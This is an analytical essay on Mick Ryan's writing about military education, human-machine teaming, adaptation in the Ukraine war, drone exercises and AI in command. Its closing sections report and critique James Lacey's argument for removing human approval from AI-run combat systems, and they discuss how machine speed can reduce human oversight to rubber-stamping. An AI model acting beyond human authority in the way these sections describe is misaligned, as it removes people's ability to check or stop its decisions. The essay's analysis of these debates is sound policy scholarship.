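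His course on technology appears to have done better. In 2021 Ryan said the college had been running Advanced Technology for Strategists for a couple of years, to teach non-engineers enough about new technology to plan with it. In late 2025 the Australian War College was still listing a course that fits this description. It ran twice a year for ten weeks, mostly online, and took senior soldiers, lieutenant colonels, colonels, public servants and people from the defence industry. Its subjects included AI, autonomous weapons, quantum computing and nuclear submarines. Students began with the basics, studied each technology, and then worked out and presented its relevance to strategy. The listing placed the course at levels 3 and 4 of joint military education, so the five-level scheme was apparently still in use too. The listing does not show whether graduates made better decisions.

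### The intellectual edge and strategic thinking

In 2019, Ryan extended the Army's idea of an intellectual edge to the whole defence force. In *An Australian Intellectual Edge for Conflict and Competition in the 21st Century*, he argued that China's rise and a new industrial revolution meant military leaders had to be prepared differently. Like the Army's strategy, the paper was based on the premise that Australia had a small force that was losing its technological lead. He wanted the next Defence White Paper to make the edge a policy goal, with funding and required outcomes to 2030. He also wanted Defence to treat education as a military capability, like ships or aircraft, which would have given teachers a stronger claim on the budget.

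In the 2020 article he distinguished an individual's ability to outthink an opponent from an institution's ability to combine many people's thinking. A force with brilliant planners could still buy the wrong equipment. He also expected humans and machines to become "truly equal partners" in much of the mental work of war, and thought militaries might have to re-educate whole generations of leaders within five to ten years. He even speculated about implanted memory.

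His next major paper, *Thinking About Strategic Thinking*, began with a question from the Chief of the Defence Force about how to build better strategic thinkers. Ryan (2021) distinguished strategic planning, which arranges resources within given limits, from strategic thinking, which questions those limits. For example, a planner might work out how to base more aircraft in northern Australia, while a strategic thinker would also ask whether aircraft were the right answer.

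Ryan read the literature, interviewed academics and senior leaders, and emailed Defence's senior leadership group to ask whether Defence had a problem with strategic thinking, what the problem was, and how to solve it. Most thought Defence's strategic thinking had to improve. They complained of too little time, too little curiosity, trouble seeing other agencies' points of view, and promotions based on the assumption that a good tactical commander would also be good at strategy. A group of mid-ranking military and civilian staff then tested his diagnosis.

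He reduced their complaints to four problems. Defence had not defined what it wanted from a strategic thinker, its culture rewarded quick results, it had no good way to select people with the aptitude, and it had no path for developing them. He thought Defence had to deal with definition and culture first. He began the definition by proposing ten skills, including curiosity, persuasion, and the courage to defend an argument to a superior. Asked whether Defence would recognise a thinker like Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, he answered "probably not".

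This was candid for a serving general writing in a Defence publication. But the evidence is mostly senior people's opinions of one another, and the second and third questions only make sense if the answer to the first is yes. Ten skills are also a lot to ask of one person. Ryan recognised this and recommended building teams with varied expertise instead of relying on a few brilliant individuals.

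### Human-machine teaming

Early in his command, Ryan wrote *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (Ryan, 2018) for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Human-machine teaming means organising people, robots and AI software to do military work together. In the paper he made his most specific forecast, that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century and that AI would shape commanders' decisions. He called this a "near certainty".

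Ryan noted in *Integrating Humans and Machines*, published in The Strategy Bridge, that the US military had more than 8,000 robots in Iraq in 2006. Growth of less than 4 per cent a year would turn 8,000 into 40,000 by 2050, so the predicted number was fairly cautious. The prediction about AI was bolder because it concerned whether people or machines would do the thinking.

Ryan summarised the study in Defense One's *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming*. He described three kinds of team:

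- **Humans and robots.** Robots would take on dull, dirty and dangerous jobs such as repairing vehicles and moving supplies, and would help schools train people more consistently.
- **Humans and AI.** Software would sort the flood of information from sensors, because the human was becoming the slowest part of a decision.
- **Augmented humans.** Technology would improve people's own abilities, for example by using neuroscience to speed up learning.

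He expected these teams to perform better, expose fewer people to danger and make new ways of fighting possible. But he also thought governments would have to decide whether to let a machine choose to kill, who was responsible if it killed the wrong person, and whether robots would make it easier to start a war. Armies would need secure networks and new training, and some specialists would lose their jobs to machines. Soldiers would have to trust equipment that might malfunction beside them.

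His example of an infantry soldier in charge of several air and ground vehicles shows how these problems connect. Suppose the soldier has three vehicles, and on a quiet march each takes 10 per cent of their attention. That leaves 70 per cent for watching the ground and listening to the section commander. Under fire, one vehicle gets stuck, another loses its signal and the third finds the enemy. If each now needs 40 per cent, the total is 120 per cent before the soldier has done anything to stay alive. (The percentages are invented, but Ryan expected the same jump in mental load.)

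Each remedy has a drawback. The army could make operating the vehicles a full-time job, but the section would lose a rifleman unless the army enlarged it. It could train the soldier for longer, but that takes time and instructors. Or it could let the vehicles act more independently, but it would then have to decide what they may do without permission. Ryan thought some functions would exceed human comprehension, so armies might have to delegate them. This is in tension with his call to settle the ethics alongside the technology, because an army that believes it has no choice is unlikely to wait until the ethical questions are settled.

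He compared the problem to earlier attempts to restrain new weapons. In *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues*, published by The Strategy Bridge, he recounted that Britain proposed banning submarines in 1922 and 1930 but won only restrictions on attacking ships before their crews and passengers were safe. The main naval powers abandoned those restrictions in the Second World War.

Ryan asked armies to spend the first five years monitoring the technology, designing forces and experimenting. They would then decide, invest and reshape themselves until about 2030. Early in the 2020s they would have to settle the size and shape of their forces, the balance between combat and other jobs, and the training to match.

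### How the forecast has fared

If small drones count as robots, Ryan was right about the number but far too cautious about the date, since the armies in Ukraine passed tens of thousands of them more than two decades earlier than he predicted. In a 2026 interview, Technology and Security's *Chaos and Interregnum*, he said that each front-line Ukrainian brigade he visited had one or two drone battalions, and each battalion had one or two drone companies. This supports his view that technology matters most when an army reorganises to use it. But the Ukrainians put many of their drones in specialist units, which differs from giving an ordinary rifleman several machines to manage.

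His hope that robots would reduce the danger to people has fared worse. Robots can reduce the danger to an army whose enemy has none, but in Ukraine both sides have them, and drones are among the main threats to soldiers.

AI already affects command, as Ryan predicted. Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026), published at West Point, reported that AI and autonomous systems were speeding up decisions in combat, and warned that technology without doctrine creates vulnerability. But "equal partners" is a much stronger claim, and Ryan now worries that people will hand over their thinking to AI. Human augmentation has changed armies least of the three.

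Western armies have been slower to reorganise than he asked. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes an experimental US Army robotics platoon, whose parent battalion tested ground robots in California in March 2024. According to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*, the Army planned to field its first such platoon, a unit of only a few dozen soldiers, in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

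The Australian Army launched a strategy for robotics and autonomous systems as early as 2018, according to *From Tools to Teammates*, an Australian Army paper on trust between soldiers and machines. Eight years later, by Ryan's count, the Army had one drone battalion for the entire force. Ryan also wrote in *The Systemic Learning Disorder in Western Military Institutions* that three and a half years of full-scale war in Ukraine passed before the defence minister commissioned a study of its lessons or sent a military attaché to Kyiv to help gather them.

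## What has he done since retiring in 2022?

Ryan left full-time service on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Lowy Institute gives that as his retirement date, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies says he moved to the Army Reserve that year. Both can be true, because an Australian officer can leave full-time service and keep a reserve commission. Since his time in Uruzgan, he had been writing about how armies adapt, and outsiders could now watch two armies adapt in a large war.

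He became an adjunct fellow at CSIS and a columnist for The Sydney Morning Herald and the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. According to AIIA Queensland, he became an adjunct professor at the University of Queensland in January 2023. The Lowy Institute made him a nonresident fellow the same year and announced his appointment as Senior Fellow for Military Studies on 2 July 2024 (Lowy Institute, 2024). He also writes a newsletter, Futura Doctrina, which published eleven posts in the first four weeks of July 2026, including a weekly round-up of the war and a study of the Emu War, a failed Australian military campaign against emus.

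The University of Queensland awarded Ryan a doctorate that month. *Doctorate Complete*, a post dated 20 July in his newsletter *Futura Doctrina*, places the ceremony in the previous week. His thesis, which included a novel, was about using historical military fiction to prepare leaders. At the Defence College he had used science fiction to get officers thinking about future equipment. He now argues that stories about past wars are a useful complement because they keep attention on people and how they cope with surprise and failure.

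Chalke Festival's *Mick Ryan*, a speaker biography, says that the Russian government sanctioned him in 2022. This is plausible because Russia sanctioned many Australians that year, but a festival biography is weak evidence of a government's decision. The Russian foreign ministry's list would show whether he was sanctioned.

### Three books

*War Transformed* came out in the month Ryan retired. It argues that new technology will change war, but that the advantage will go to countries that combine it with good ideas, suitable organisations and well-educated people. Historians had defined military effectiveness as turning resources into fighting power. Ryan's definition adds the capacity to influence, and places the armed forces within a wider national effort.

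Ryan's novel *White Sun War* (2023) is about a war over Taiwan. The story makes his ideas about future conflict easier to picture, but it can't test them because he decides what both sides do and how the fighting turns out.

*The War for Ukraine* (2024) has the clearest thesis of the three. Ryan argues that strategy and adaptation mattered more than anything else in the war, and that Ukraine had gained an advantage over Russia in both. Nicole found this convincing in *Learning Victory*, a favourable review for The Cipher Brief. Nicole also noted that Ryan was careful to call his observations "lessons" and not "lessons learned", because an army has learned a lesson only when it changes something. Saeed (2026), in the *Journal of European Studies*, also admired the book but thought it leaned towards the Ukrainian perspective and sometimes gave little attention to Ukraine's mistakes.

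This criticism is more serious because Ryan's account stops at the NATO summit in Vilnius in July 2023, soon after Ukraine's counteroffensive began. The offensive failed to break through the Russian defences, so the book ends just before some of the events that are hardest to reconcile with its thesis.

In an essay of 24 August 2022, Ryan wrote about how Ukraine was "winning in the adaptation battle". *Adaptation War* (2025), a report he wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank concerned with technology and security, cites the essay. Within a fortnight of the essay, Ukraine launched a surprise offensive that routed Russian forces in Kharkiv Province, and in November it retook the city of Kherson. Ryan's judgement looked very good that autumn but much less so a year later. In February 2024 he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* titled "Russia's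 Adaptation Advantage".

He deserves credit for changing his mind in print, although the book published six months later still gave the more hopeful account. On this evidence, a lead in adaptation can disappear in less than two years, so it is a poor predictor of who will win a long war.

### How the adaptation argument works

Ryan believes no army can predict its next war well enough to prepare for it fully, so it needs a reliable way to correct itself. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a 2025 speech at the Australian National University, he divided this process into five tasks: watching the army's surroundings, judging what will work in them, making a change, keeping and sharing what the army learns, and measuring the result.

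For example, a brigade that keeps losing supply trucks to drones might notice the losses, guess that nets over the road would help, put them up, tell the neighbouring brigades, and count the trucks it loses the next month. If it doesn't count, it may keep hanging nets that don't work, and if it tells nobody, every other brigade has to lose its own trucks before it learns the same lesson.

The nets are an example of tactical adaptation, which helps an army win battles. Strategic adaptation helps a country win the war, for example by getting factories to produce what the front needs. The two can happen at different speeds. In Ryan's account, Ukrainian units invent quickly, but their system does not always connect the front line to the people running the war. The Russians invent less but copy fast. In his early 2026 interview with Technology and Security, he said Russia had made more progress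 than Ukraine in strategic learning, partly by connecting industry to lessons from the front.

In his speech, Ryan quotes an estimate that innovation cycles in Ukraine take between a week and about three months. At that pace, an inventor may have only a few weeks' advantage, and the side that can make the most copies may gain more than the side that invented it.

Ryan (2025) extends the argument beyond Ukraine in *Adaptation War*, the short paper that preceded the full SCSP report. He argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have formed a "learning and adaptation bloc". They have no formal four-way alliance, but a network of agreements lets them pass lessons to one another. North Korean soldiers have fought alongside Russians and gained experience they could use against South Korea. Ryan says the four countries also share methods of evading sanctions and spreading misinformation.

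Ryan lists reasons why a lesson might not spread, such as corruption, rivalry between services and the demand for political conformity in the Chinese military. He also recommends more research into how these exchanges "are, and are not" affecting military effectiveness, which suggests he doesn't yet know how large the effect is. Laird (2025), in *The Learning Wars*, largely agrees with Ryan but thinks Communist Party control stifles innovation by junior Chinese soldiers. The evidence that the four countries exchange lessons is fairly good, but the evidence that their armies fight better as a result is weaker, at least outside Russia and North Korea.

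Finally, Ryan argues that Western forces learn too slowly. In his June 2026 Lowy analysis, he borrows a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Single-loop learning corrects errors within an existing method, as when an army spaces its tanks further apart after drone attacks. Double-loop learning questions the method itself, for example by asking whether to send tanks forward in columns at all. Ryan thinks armies are good at single-loop learning but resist double-loop learning, partly because they promote people who conform.

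Ryan's most striking example concerns two radar aircraft. In 2023 attackers targeted a Russian A-50 at an airbase in Belarus, 200 kilometres from the front. In March 2026 an Iranian strike destroyed an American E-3 parked in the open in Saudi Arabia, about 700 kilometres from Iran. Ryan argues that the US Air Force had years of warning. The 2023 attack was a weaker warning than he implies, since the A-50 was intact according to the headline of the news report he cites. But Ukraine's later drone raids on Russian airfields made the danger hard to miss.

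Some of the gap Ryan attributes to culture probably comes from comparing countries at war with countries at peace. Ukraine has to learn quickly to survive, while an army that isn't losing trucks has no monthly count of losses to learn from. Ryan accepts part of this objection, and the SCSP report treats adaptation before a war, during the transition to war and in war as separate problems. But he argues that habits formed in peacetime determine how quickly an army starts learning once fighting begins. That is reasonable, and the owner of the E-3 was already at war, so the difference between war and peace doesn't explain every case.

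His remedies are mostly about leadership. He wants senior officers to state which failures they will accept, and selection panels to consider whether candidates take risks and help subordinates learn. He also wants an Indo-Pacific version of NATO's centre for collecting lessons, similar to but larger than the single lessons board he proposed in the Ryan Review. The Lowy Institute (2026) quotes him as saying that his recommendations for Australia "are not radical". Most of them aren't, though armies have found such changes easier to endorse than to carry out.

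In *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Ryan (2025) draws ten lessons from the war in Ukraine. He does not want Australia simply to copy Ukraine, so he passes the lessons through four filters: distance, terrain and weather, politics, and the enemy. According to Laird's summary, Hawaii is 6,400 kilometres from Guam, and forest covers 60 to 90 per cent of many Pacific countries, compared with 17 per cent of Ukraine. Thick vegetation makes drone surveillance harder, and typhoons can stop operations. China also has the world's largest navy and far more industry than Russia. These filters are among the most useful things Ryan has written since retiring, because planners can use them to reject lessons as well as adopt them.

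### What one exercise can show

In *We Need to Do Better*, Ryan (2026) describes an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany in April and May 2026, in which an American armoured brigade trained against an opposing force that included Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone unit. Reconnaissance drones found the American vehicles by their dust, and armed drones then attacked them. The brigade lost vehicles so quickly that the organisers had to put them back into play to keep the exercise going. Ryan blames "a failure of humility and leadership" as well as technology, and gives a "resounding" no when asking whether an Australian force would do better.

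Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company in the exercise, gave a different account in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. His soldiers lacked the counter-drone equipment they wanted because their brigade was not in the Army's programme for trying out new technology. They spread out and hid their vehicles within hours, then drove through steep gullies where Nemesis did not expect them. They still lost tanks and other armoured vehicles, but Watson thought the armour had helped them cross difficult ground. He also noticed that the skies cleared of drones when his troops went after the operators. Although Watson was defending his own unit, as Ryan once did in writing about Uruzgan, he had seen the exercise first-hand.

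According to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, observers could score a drone as a threat if it merely approached a vehicle or hovered over it. In a real battle, some of those drones would miss, lose their signal or fail to explode, but any crews they killed could not return to the fight.

The exercise revealed a weakness, but an exercise like this cannot show how often the weakness would be fatal, and it is a poor way to find the cause. The Daily Wire's *American Tanks and Soldiers Overwhelmed by Ukrainian Drones in War Games* reported that the Americans improved each time they repeated the scenario. It also quoted an Army official as saying that newer brigades with the latest equipment and tactics had done much better in similar exercises. If so, the defeated brigade's main problem may have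 been the equipment and tactics the Army had given it. That still supports Ryan's complaint about slow institutions, because somebody senior decided which brigades would get the new equipment first, but it gives much less support to the charge that the brigade lacked humility.

Two other exercises support this result. In May 2026 fifteen Ukrainian soldiers played the enemy in a Swedish-led exercise, and The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* describes a similar outcome. Litnarovych's *NATO Drills Reveal Drone Warfare Could Eliminate Two Battalions in a Day* reports on another exercise from 2025. The three results are good evidence that ordinary NATO units were unready for experienced drone crews. None of the exercises tested an Australian unit, so Ryan bases his answer about Australia on what he knows of its equipment and training.

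That part of his case is fairly strong. He points out that the Australian Army trains with very few drones and has no ranges that simulate constant drone attack and no drone units in its battalions or brigades. He wants every soldier to learn counter-drone skills to the same standard as weapons handling, drone platoons in combat units, and a reserve brigade converted to autonomous warfare. He also wants money for hiding and hardening northern bases, since China could attack the Army before it left home. The article allows for the Pacific's distances but not for its forests, which Watson's company found useful and which Ryan's own 2025 paper had treated as a reason for caution.

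### Advisory work

Ryan discloses at the end of the version Lowy published that he consults for defence and security companies, including the American drone maker Skydio. His author page at the Australian Army Research Centre, *Mick Ryan*, also lists SCSP, the defence venture capital company Beaten Zone, the military information publisher Janes, and the company Useful Fiction.

Ryan advises Skydio, which could sell more drones if armies took his advice, but that doesn't show that the company influenced the article. He was already predicting tens of thousands of military robots in 2018, while still in uniform, and he constantly argues that technology is useless without new organisations, which does little to promote drone sales. Who pays him also doesn't change the evidence about the exercise. But readers have reason to seek a second opinion when he moves from saying that the Army is vulnerable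 to saying what it should buy.

In the 2026 interview, Ryan said that defence officials were too afraid of talking to industry, blamed "probity zealots", and called for more help for small and medium Australian companies. He may be right, since Ukraine's drone makers work closely with soldiers. Yet probity rules exist partly to manage the influence of people who advise both governments and suppliers, and Ryan has a stake, perhaps his most direct one, in how strict they are.

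### AI and the decisions people should keep

Ryan told Technology and Security that the most revolutionary change in war was the ability to learn and adapt at speed, rather than AI or drones. But he also wants armies to use AI to learn faster. In the 2025 speech he proposed using it in all five tasks of adaptation and in "counteradaptation", disrupting how an enemy learns by deceiving its sensors, corrupting its lessons or making its officers more afraid to report failure.

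Ryan warned that an enemy could corrupt the data an army learns from, so that it confidently learned the wrong lessons. He also cited critics who thought Israel's reliance on AI helped Hamas achieve surprise in October 2023, because human analysts had given warnings that the software did not confirm. By 2026 his main worry was that people might hand their thinking over to AI and lose the skill, as they lose a language they don't practise. He said AI should extend their thinking instead.

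He therefore wants AI to run wargames, offer options and diagnose problems while humans make the large decisions about strategy and policy. Above all, he would never give AI any control over nuclear weapons, because it has no stake in the outcome, no relatives who might suffer and no empathy. People, he argues, have avoided a nuclear holocaust for 81 years despite their stupidity. This is a much smaller role for AI than he foresaw in 2020, when he expected "truly equal partners".

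Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), by James Lacey of the US Marine Corps War College, takes almost the opposite view. Lacey argues that a military will lose if it keeps humans "in the loop", approving each action, or even "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. He imagines millions of drones and software agents fighting faster than any staff could follow. If a swarm of 10,000 drones lost 1,000 at its first target, an agent would redirect the rest at once, and an opponent that paused to ask a general would already have lost. People would do their work beforehand by writing an enormous statement of the commander's intent, which would be their last order to the machines.

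Ryan and Lacey agree on more than this suggests. Both think that humans must make the decision to start a war, and Ryan would not call a computer's redirection of a few thousand drones a large decision. But in Lacey's scenario, agents could also abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait to seek better opportunities elsewhere, which would be a very large decision for Taiwan.

The best reply to Ryan is that a human can have the authority to decide without having the time to use it. Lacey says the American military planned and executed more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. A large staff might be able to review targets at that rate, but Lacey also cites a report that Israeli commanders had only 20 seconds to judge some targets suggested by software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, argues that this kind of pressure turns supervision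 into rubber-stamping. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, warns that people in machine-speed systems may keep only an illusion of control. Ryan's rule needs a way to protect time for thinking, which he hasn't supplied.

Lacey's argument has a more dangerous gap. He wants humans to decide when to start a war because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear war before. Yet he would let military systems defend themselves without permission once an enemy attacks, so a machine would have to decide whether the attack was real. If it mistook a false alarm for an attack, the other side's machines could treat its response as a first strike, and the two countries could be at war before either government had chosen it. Speed is most valuable when an attack may be under way, but so is a person who can reject a false warning.
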